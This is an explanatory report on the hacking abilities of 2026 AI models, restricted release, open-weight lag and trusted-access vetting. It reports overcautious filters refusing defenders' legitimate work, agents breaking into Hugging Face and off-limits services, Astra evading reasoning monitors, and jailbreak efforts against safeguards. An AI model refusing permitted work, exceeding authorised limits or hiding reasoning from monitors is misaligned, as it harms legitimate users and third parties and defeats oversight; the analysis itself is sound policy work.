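The best-known confirmed losses were leaks by people who already had a copy. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of its release to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither model was a serious hacking tool, but both cases are relevant to the copies that governments now want, because each copy outside the company adds people who could leak it.

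### How ability spreads without a breach

Hacking ability tends to come with general progress in AI, so it can spread without theft. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long simulated attacks run by Irregular. The best closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had solved some by the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

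Mid-priced models have also improved. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers tests, run between January and July, of the strongest models in several price ranges. The cheaper ones included Anthropic's Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2. XBOW's Albert Ziegler told Johnson that these models had not exactly caught up with the frontier but had become good enough to be worth using at their price.

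GPT-5.5, which XBOW treats as slightly behind the frontier, missed 10% of the flaws in its tests, compared with 40% for GPT-5. It also did better without a program's source code, which outside attackers often lack, than GPT-5 had done with it. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it benefits if customers think that low-budget attackers have become dangerous, but its findings fit AISI's. Mid-priced models also differ in how much control they leave. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Opus 4.7, but nobody can do that for every copy of GLM-5.2.

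Open-weight models are often cheaper as well. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. But *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

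Users can also get more from the models they already have. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. They found 21 when working separately and 266 when sharing information, which took about four times as much computing.

Chinese companies make large claims about their own tools. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates high or critical, some of them in the Linux kernel. According to RUSI's commentary, the security firm 360 has reported significant progress with a vulnerability-finding system it developed itself. 360's claim deserves less weight because outsiders can't test its internal system, whereas they can download and test GLM-5.3. If 360's claim is true, American limits on who may use Mythos would make little difference to the company.

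### How many months a restricted model keeps its lead

A restricted model's lead over rival closed models can be short. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)). Epoch AI's index showed that the gap between the two models was wider than these results suggest. The company behind a rival closed model can refuse and monitor requests, so the arrival of an equally strong open-weight model matters more for misuse.

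AISI estimates that delay by finding closed models that performed about as well as an open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks. On long simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump in performance that came with Mythos Preview.

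Open-weight models at first seemed far behind the best models at hacking. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 took full control of its target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models averaged 20. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. GLM-5.3 arrived a month later and did far better. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

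The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by about four months, AsiaOne reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its higher estimate on Epoch AI's combined index. The two estimates use different sets of tests, and neither method is precise enough for the difference between them to mean much.

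The newest comparison is between Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June. On 8 December AISI reported that the two performed about equally on its new simulated networks. On a small network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the result puts the delay at about six months.

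These results suggest that a restricted model keeps its lead over open-weight ones for four to seven months, most likely five or six. The lead may last longer against well-defended targets. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, though two newer OpenAI models had. If the same delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model will break into Zero Energy between about March and June 2027. This fits the NCSC's forecast, which Martin quotes, that open-weight models are likely to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

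The delay also limits the value of stolen weights. A thief gets the model about half a year sooner than by waiting for an equivalent open-weight one. That half year may still be very valuable to an intelligence agency, especially if the victim doesn't know about the theft.

### Open-weight models in American policy

In early August 2026 the White House told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". (People often use "open source" loosely for open-weight models.)

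The administration argues that open models lower costs, support academic research and let companies and governments use AI without handing sensitive data to a supplier. Cairncross added that regulation would stifle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The administration also wants American models to become the world's standard before Chinese ones do. This is a real concern, and Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

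There is also a security argument for open models. Z.ai says advanced defensive tools should be available to developers of open-source software and small security teams, not just to a few closed-model companies. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that its abilities can help defenders.

These are better arguments for promoting open-weight models than for leaving them untested. Testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model because its maker can't correct a mistake afterwards, as a closed model's maker can. Such testing is also feasible, since AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The executive order forbids mandatory licensing, so a bad result would not have blocked a release, but it could have given defenders some warning.

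One argument for the exclusion is that Chinese developers would have little reason to submit their models to a classified American test. The programme would then mainly burden the American open-weight developers that the administration wants to help, even though the strongest open-weight models came from China. But a voluntary test of up to 30 days is a fairly small burden, and American agencies can assess Chinese models without the developers' cooperation, as CAISI already does.

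The US government may change its position on open models. By mid-August the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them, Axios reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the most advanced models. His warning may be right, but OpenAI would also gain commercially from limits on such models.

### The forms compared

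The table gives the usual position for each form. A contract or a court order can change it.

| Form of access | Who can see the use | Who can set limits | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's service | The company | The company and its government | The company, sometimes on its government's orders |
| Copy on a government network | The agency | The agency, and the company through its contract and training | The agency; the company can only withhold new versions |
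| Early access for testing | The testers, and the company if it runs the model | The company and the testers, by agreement | The company, but the testers keep what they learned |
| Open-weight model | The user | The user | The user, for that copy only |
| Resold or stolen account | The company, often without knowing who the user is | The company and the reseller | The company, one account at a time |
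| Model trained on another's outputs | The new model's owner | The new model's owner | The new model's owner, unless it releases the weights |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The thief | The thief |

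## Restricted release and the argument for it

A company that runs its model as a service can choose who uses it and for what. Restricted release means giving a model, or its strongest functions, only to chosen users. News reports often confuse it with three other choices:

- A delay keeps the model from all outside users until a later date. The company gains time to improve its safeguards, but outside defenders can't use the model in the meantime.
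- General release with safeguards lets anyone use the model and relies on refusals, filters and monitoring to stop misuse.
- Permanent withholding means that nobody outside the company ever gets the model.

Companies often combine these restrictions. Anthropic restricted access to all of Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, then released it to the public in September with safeguards and limited its strongest hacking functions to selected users.

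### The four premises

The argument for restricting a model that is good at hacking has four premises:

1. The model gives attackers something they lack.
2. Restriction keeps it from them for a useful time.
3. Defenders use that time to fix flaws.
4. The harm to the people refused is smaller than the harm avoided.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If attackers can already do what the model does, withholding it protects nobody. If defenders don't fix their software in time, the restriction only postpones the attacks. The third premise has the best public evidence, because Anthropic has published running totals of the flaws it reported and the fixes that followed.

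### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start. It gave access through Project Glasswing, which began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic also promised free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

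*Expanding Project Glasswing* announced on 2 June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The new members work in energy, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they also include NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

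### How many flaws defenders fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Companies like these own their code and pay people to repair it, so the third premise is most convincing in their case. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed.

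The record for open-source software is more detailed. Anthropic has itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reports the flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from its current version (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
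|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a known fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

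That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and some of the reports were too recent to expect a fix. Maintainers also seem to fix serious flaws first. In May they had fixed 14% of the serious ones and 6% of the total. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure that.

The main bottleneck is the number of people available to check, report and fix flaws. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found. They confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many others. It also sent maintainers 3,225 findings that no outside firm had checked. In May, some maintainers had already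 asked Anthropic to slow down.

Engineers to make the repairs seem to matter more than access to the strongest model. In the three weeks before the May update, companies used Claude Security, a product based on the publicly available Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The 2,100 may include many minor flaws, but the comparison suggests that defenders could have done much of this work without a restricted model.

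### What attackers lacked, and for how long

The first premise is more convincing for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Anthropic accepts that publicly available models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and says these models are worse at exploiting flaws. VulnCheck noticed that maintainers had fixed several of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them. In one case, another firm, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders can find the same flaws with other tools, attackers can too.

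The premise therefore holds best for attackers who want working exploits for well-defended software, which means intelligence agencies, militaries and the most ambitious gangs.

A common objection to the second premise is that rivals' releases soon end the benefit. Within a week, on 14 April, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer limits on security work, to the most thoroughly vetted members of its trusted-access programme, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview on one important test. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many companies would soon have equally capable models.

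But OpenAI limited its models' hacking functions too, so much of the benefit lasted until a comparable open-weight model arrived, less than five months after Mythos Preview. The delay helped Firefox's users, because Mozilla fixed the browser's flaws quickly, but it was too short for most of the open-source projects. In early November, more than two months after the open-weight release, about seven in eight of the reported flaws still had no known fix.

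Outsiders also got around the restriction, reaching Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. An intelligence agency with the same access would have had good reason to hide it better.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for possible misuse. When they detect a request related to hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking classifiers.

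The release of Fable 5 in June narrowed the restriction from a whole model to certain uses. From April to June, people outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview, even for ordinary programming. From June they could use Fable 5, a model of the same class, for most purposes, but Opus 4.8 answered requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

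Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company went from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to releasing a public version. The change looks even faster in Anthropic's own posts. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It launched Fable 5 18 days later and said its safeguards were now strong enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, so the launch may simply have followed the last round of tests, but the short gap is a reason for doubt.

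Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such tricks, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help with this, it now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, which means the public release depends on monitoring users as well as refusing requests.

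### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's decisions follow its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which ties safeguards to capability levels. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached only "High".

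A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most important evidence. OpenAI's experts gave the model source code, standard tools and a goal, but no ideas about how to proceed. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened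 operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

The rating still required judgement, because the threshold requires "many" targets and doesn't define "hardened", and a browser and an operating system are only two targets. Irregular, which also tested the model for OpenAI, found zero-days in other products but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI rated the model too high, it erred on the side of caution, since a higher rating obliged it to add safeguards.

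Press accounts of Astra's "pause" tend to merge two events. OpenAI first stopped some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI paused the training to secure the systems in which it trains its models. In August, it stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules and delayed parts of the model's development and release, because Astra's hacking ability might warrant a Critical rating.

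### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Software developers and paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says in its headline that OpenAI released Astra because the model had taken "years of research and big bets". OpenAI instead said that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet its policy, that it wanted many people to benefit from AI, and that defenders needed such models to find flaws before attackers did. It also had an obvious commercial reason to sell its best model.

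In OpenAI's tests, the safeguards greatly reduced the share of hacking requests Astra completed. With ordinary access, it completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue, the less restricted access for vetted defenders. For authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. In a separate test of advanced hacking requests that went beyond the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue.

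OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in its monitors, which partly rely on reading the model's written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety rules less often than the earlier model, so it may need less supervision, but that supervision is less reliable when it is needed.

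### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September OpenAI withdrew its next planned version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and never released it. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, linked the withdrawal to security concerns. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the model had failed the company's own safety and alignment standards. Alignment means how reliably a model does what its developers intend, so the problem probably lay at least partly in the model's behaviour. This is the closest any of these companies has come to permanently withholding a finished model, although OpenAI released a successor within two months.

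GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. It kept the Critical rating and scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test of building exploits for recent flaws. OpenAI therefore tightened the safeguards on high-risk security work. But paying users got the model on the first day, and Daybreak organisations did not get a short head start as they had in September.

GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, may matter more. It is OpenAI's model for everyday use, and developers can buy it for a quarter of Astra's price, but OpenAI also rated it Critical. In early September, OpenAI had released only one model with that rating and treated it as exceptional. Eleven weeks later, its everyday model had the same rating. OpenAI no longer keeps models at this level scarce, so it now relies on filters and vetting to protect the public.

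### The people refused

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Refusals mostly burden security workers, whose legitimate requests often look like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face had the same problem in July when it tried to investigate the attack on its own systems. Anthropic says that Fable 5's filters are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but someone who tests software for a living may trigger them throughout the day.

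Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that, before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards could also slow or stop harmless work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through a developer's own software would stop. Anthropic made Fable 5's filters overcautious so that it could release the model sooner.

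Nobody can observe the harm that restricting a model prevents. OpenAI planned its safeguards around three disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in losses. NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, gives an idea of the scale. A restriction that lowered the chance of one such attack by one percentage point would prevent $100 million of expected damage. That would justify a lot of inconvenience, but there is no good public estimate of how much any restriction lowers the chance, or of how much harm is done by refusing defensive work.

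The premise is most plausible when the restriction is narrow and defenders can get past it quickly. The case for restriction is therefore stronger with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than it was with the original limits on Mythos Preview. The premise weakens once attackers have a comparable open-weight model, because they can then work without refusals while some defenders still wait for approval.

### Whether restriction was marketing

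Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and sceptics asked what Glasswing had found. VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of software flaws for entries, known as CVEs, that mentioned Anthropic. It found 75, of which 40 credited the company's researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing.

That was an early count, and makers usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. By November Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 CVE records for flaws found by its models. The flaws were real, since outside firms had confirmed nearly all those they checked and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws the models had found. That doesn't prove the restriction was necessary, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for it, such as a shortage of computing capacity, which it gave as its reason for limiting subscribers' use of Fable 5. The restriction could still be justified even if Anthropic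 also benefited from it.

### Who gains from early access

Restricted release also favours the organisations that get access first, and most of the launch partners were very large. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are investors in Anthropic. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they could learn to use a model that their smaller competitors could not buy.

Anthropic's best reply is that billions of people use these companies' software. Fixing a flaw in Windows or the iPhone also protects small businesses outside Glasswing, so starting with the biggest makers probably prevented the most harm per organisation admitted. The June expansion and the free scanning of open-source projects spread the benefit further. But none of this removes the commercial advantage. Anthropic could have reduced it by admitting more small security firms at the start, though each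 extra member would also have made a leak more likely.

Concentration of power is a more serious problem than commercial advantage. In November, 4,458 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were, as far as it knew, still unfixed. Few intelligence agencies can have a stockpile that large, although many of the flaws are minor and the maintainers also know about them. A spy who stole the list would save a great deal of work. Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding until the disclosure period ends, which hides the details from the public but doesn't protect the company's own copy of the list.

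Anthropic also has much influence over whose defenders get help first. It is an American company that openly wants the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, so a hospital in a country outside that group may have to wait. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work, but in October it moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged verification programme of its own.

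General release would spread this power more widely, including to attackers. Putting a government in charge would avoid relying on a company's judgement, but many governments have spy agencies that would like to keep some of the flaws secret. An independent body looks better than either, provided it publishes how it chooses members and can protect a list of unfixed flaws at least as well as Anthropic does.

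### What the companies said about states and criminals

Anthropic linked its April decision to the general threat from attackers. It named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks and estimated that cybercrime might cost $500 billion a year. It did not say that any of those governments, or any criminal gang, had tried to get Mythos Preview.

Anthropic was more specific about demand in June. It expected people who could make money from cyberattacks to try to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and designed them accordingly. It also added the filter against copying after finding large-scale attempts to use Claude's answers to train rival models in what it called authoritarian countries. Those attempts are evidence of demand for the model's abilities, though not specifically for hacking.

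OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards for both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. It also said it was limiting access to Daybreak by "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions", but did not name them. Its August delay, however, followed from the model's test results under a policy written years earlier, which would have applied regardless of who wanted the model. The July pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra had even less to do with demand, because both were mainly about how OpenAI's own models behaved.

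The claim that either company withheld a model because a particular spy agency or gang wanted it is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for Anthropic, which had already caught state-backed hackers and extortionists using its weaker models and could expect them to want a stronger one. Demand from friendly governments probably helped widen access. Anthropic consulted the US government before it expanded access in June, and NATO was reportedly among the organisations that received it.

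## Deciding who counts as a trusted user

A company that limits hacking functions to trusted users can't leave the model to decide whom to trust, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A maintainer would ask that before fixing a program, and a thief with a copy of the program could ask the same before attacking the people who run it. The thief can also claim to be the maintainer, and nothing in the conversation would prove otherwise.

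OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a model's response can depend on the user's account. When asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered help with detecting the flaw. The version for vetted defenders built the demonstration but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more specialised work, ran it on the server. Nothing in the request showed who owned the server. OpenAI had in effect already decided whether to allow the test when it chose which accounts could use which version.

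### Four kinds of check

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for vetted users. Their checks cover who the user is, what they ask for, whether they have permission to test the target, and what monitoring finds afterwards.

Identity checks become stricter as access grows. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks. A testing firm applying for this tier normally needs a credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw, and must attest that it runs background checks. Specialized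 Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

Checks on the request separate work that is almost always harmful from work that attackers or defenders might do. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, says Anthropic blocks all users from tasks such as writing ransomware, but can lift its block on exploiting a flaw for vetted users. Under its May rules, OpenAI also kept blocking requests to steal passwords or deploy malware, even from vetted defenders.

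The check on permission is the weakest because it relies heavily on the user's word. OpenAI lets members test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The model can't check with the owner, so some of the protection has to come from the user's own network, as Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Illumio sells that kind of protection, but Goller is right that an agent on an isolated test machine is much less able to attack other people's systems. Isolation helps prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks, since a user who wants to attack strangers won't isolate the machine.

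Monitoring can catch people who lied on their applications, but only after they have started using the model. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use, has people review automated alerts, and can withdraw access at any time. Some organisations are exempt from record-keeping, which presumably leaves Anthropic with less to investigate. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The company can therefore restrict a user when the evidence is too weak to justify closing the account.

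### OpenAI's schemes up to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI started its trusted-access scheme as a pilot in February 2026. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber and began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. At the time, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations it chose. The approaches have since become more alike, because Anthropic now takes applications and OpenAI reserves its strongest hacking model for selected customers.

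In August OpenAI divided the scheme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with ordinary access and only 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%. An earlier specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained of persistent refusals even after being vetted.

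OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for vulnerability research, on 5 November. The company initially gave the model to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Members of Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it, and by default their software can reach it only from approved networks.

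OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the model stays within the limits that researchers set. OpenAI tested this by giving the model a hard task near other services that were easy to break into but off limits. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that, without any safety instructions, the model broke the limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The improvement addresses the kind of failure that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July, but it protects people only if the user sets honest limits. A criminal would name the victim as the target, and a perfectly obedient model would attack only that victim.

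Riley also reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks. OpenAI claims a wider advantage for GPT-6 Cyber. If Irregular is right, approved customers gain more from fewer refusals than from greater ability.

Blue membership has become less useful with the newest models. At the end of November, OpenAI gave Blue members the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. Blue members who wanted fewer refusals had to use an older or less capable model, or belong to an organisation with Red approval.

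### How a small error rate affects honest users

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still block mostly honest requests. Suppose users send 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones. About 91% of the requests it blocks are therefore honest, because honest requests are so much more common.

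These numbers are assumptions, and the companies' published rules don't give the real ones. Anthropic's figure for how often users trigger Fable 5's filters doesn't show how often the filters are wrong.

A filter can be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are honest. The one in this example blocks about ten and a half honest requests for each malicious one, so it is worth having if stopping one malicious request prevents more harm than interrupting ten or 11 honest tasks causes. That could easily be true for ransomware attacks on hospitals. But the filter wrongly blocks the same people repeatedly. If errors are independent, a security worker who sends 100 requests a day has a 63% chance each day of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99^100).

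Vetting can reduce that cost. Suppose that vetted users send 80% of the honest requests and that the filter no longer applies to them.

| Assumption | Honest requests blocked | Malicious requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| The filter applies to everyone | 9,990 | 50 |
| Vetted users skip the filter | 1,998 | 50 |
| Vetted users skip the filter, and 10% of malicious requests come from vetted accounts | 1,998 | 145 |

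Vetting cuts wrongful blocks by four-fifths. But in the last row the number of malicious requests that get through nearly triples, even though only one in about 8,000 requests from vetted accounts is malicious. This is a good reason for companies to keep some filters and monitoring for users they have approved.

A developer can also make each mistake less harmful. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 by passing flagged hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In the example above, 9,990 honest requests would get a weaker answer instead of none. That answer may be good enough for reviewing code, since earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but it helps less with confirming that a flaw is exploitable. It's also important that Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Otherwise, a tester might take a clean result from the weaker model as proof that the software was safe.

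Passing requests on to a weaker model also creates a security risk, because a malicious user still gets whatever help that model's own safeguards allow. This is acceptable only as long as the weaker model adds little to what attackers already have. People who need more can avoid the switch through Anthropic's verification programme, which gives members access to Mythos.

### Five hard cases

The identity check holds back honest users such as independent security testers. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier or for Daybreak Blue, but the higher tiers are for organisations. A tester who sets up a company can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. But without a credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw, the company must be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers. These requirements make applicants easier to hold responsible,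 but they shut out some skilled people who work alone, including those who might find flaws that nobody else is looking for.

A contractor with an undisclosed client may easily pass the identity check, because it really is a security firm. The decision therefore depends on whether the owner of the target systems has given permission. A client can approve ordinary testing of its own systems, but a foreign ministry won't have agreed to be targeted by an intelligence agency. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a member offers to customers, and a named company officer has to sign off. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

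A contractor can still lie about the client, and monitoring might detect work on systems that belong to no known customer. It would be much less likely to detect a contractor looking for flaws in its own copy of a program, because that looks the same as honest research and touches nobody else's network. Requiring firms to name every client would help, but honest clients often want to keep their security problems private, and the AI company would hold a list of organisations with security weaknesses.

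The identity of an allied country's intelligence service is rarely in doubt, so the decision again depends on what it has permission to target. OpenAI has a separate application route for governments, and Anthropic has one for government red teams. Under the published rules, the service could test its own defences but not break into another country's systems, so it would need a separate arrangement to use a model for spying. Even if it uses the model only for defence, the AI company may keep records of which systems it tested and what it found. Access also depends on the US government. Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier with US officials, and the American ban on foreign nationals' access in June 2026 showed how quickly a foreign user can lose access to a model.

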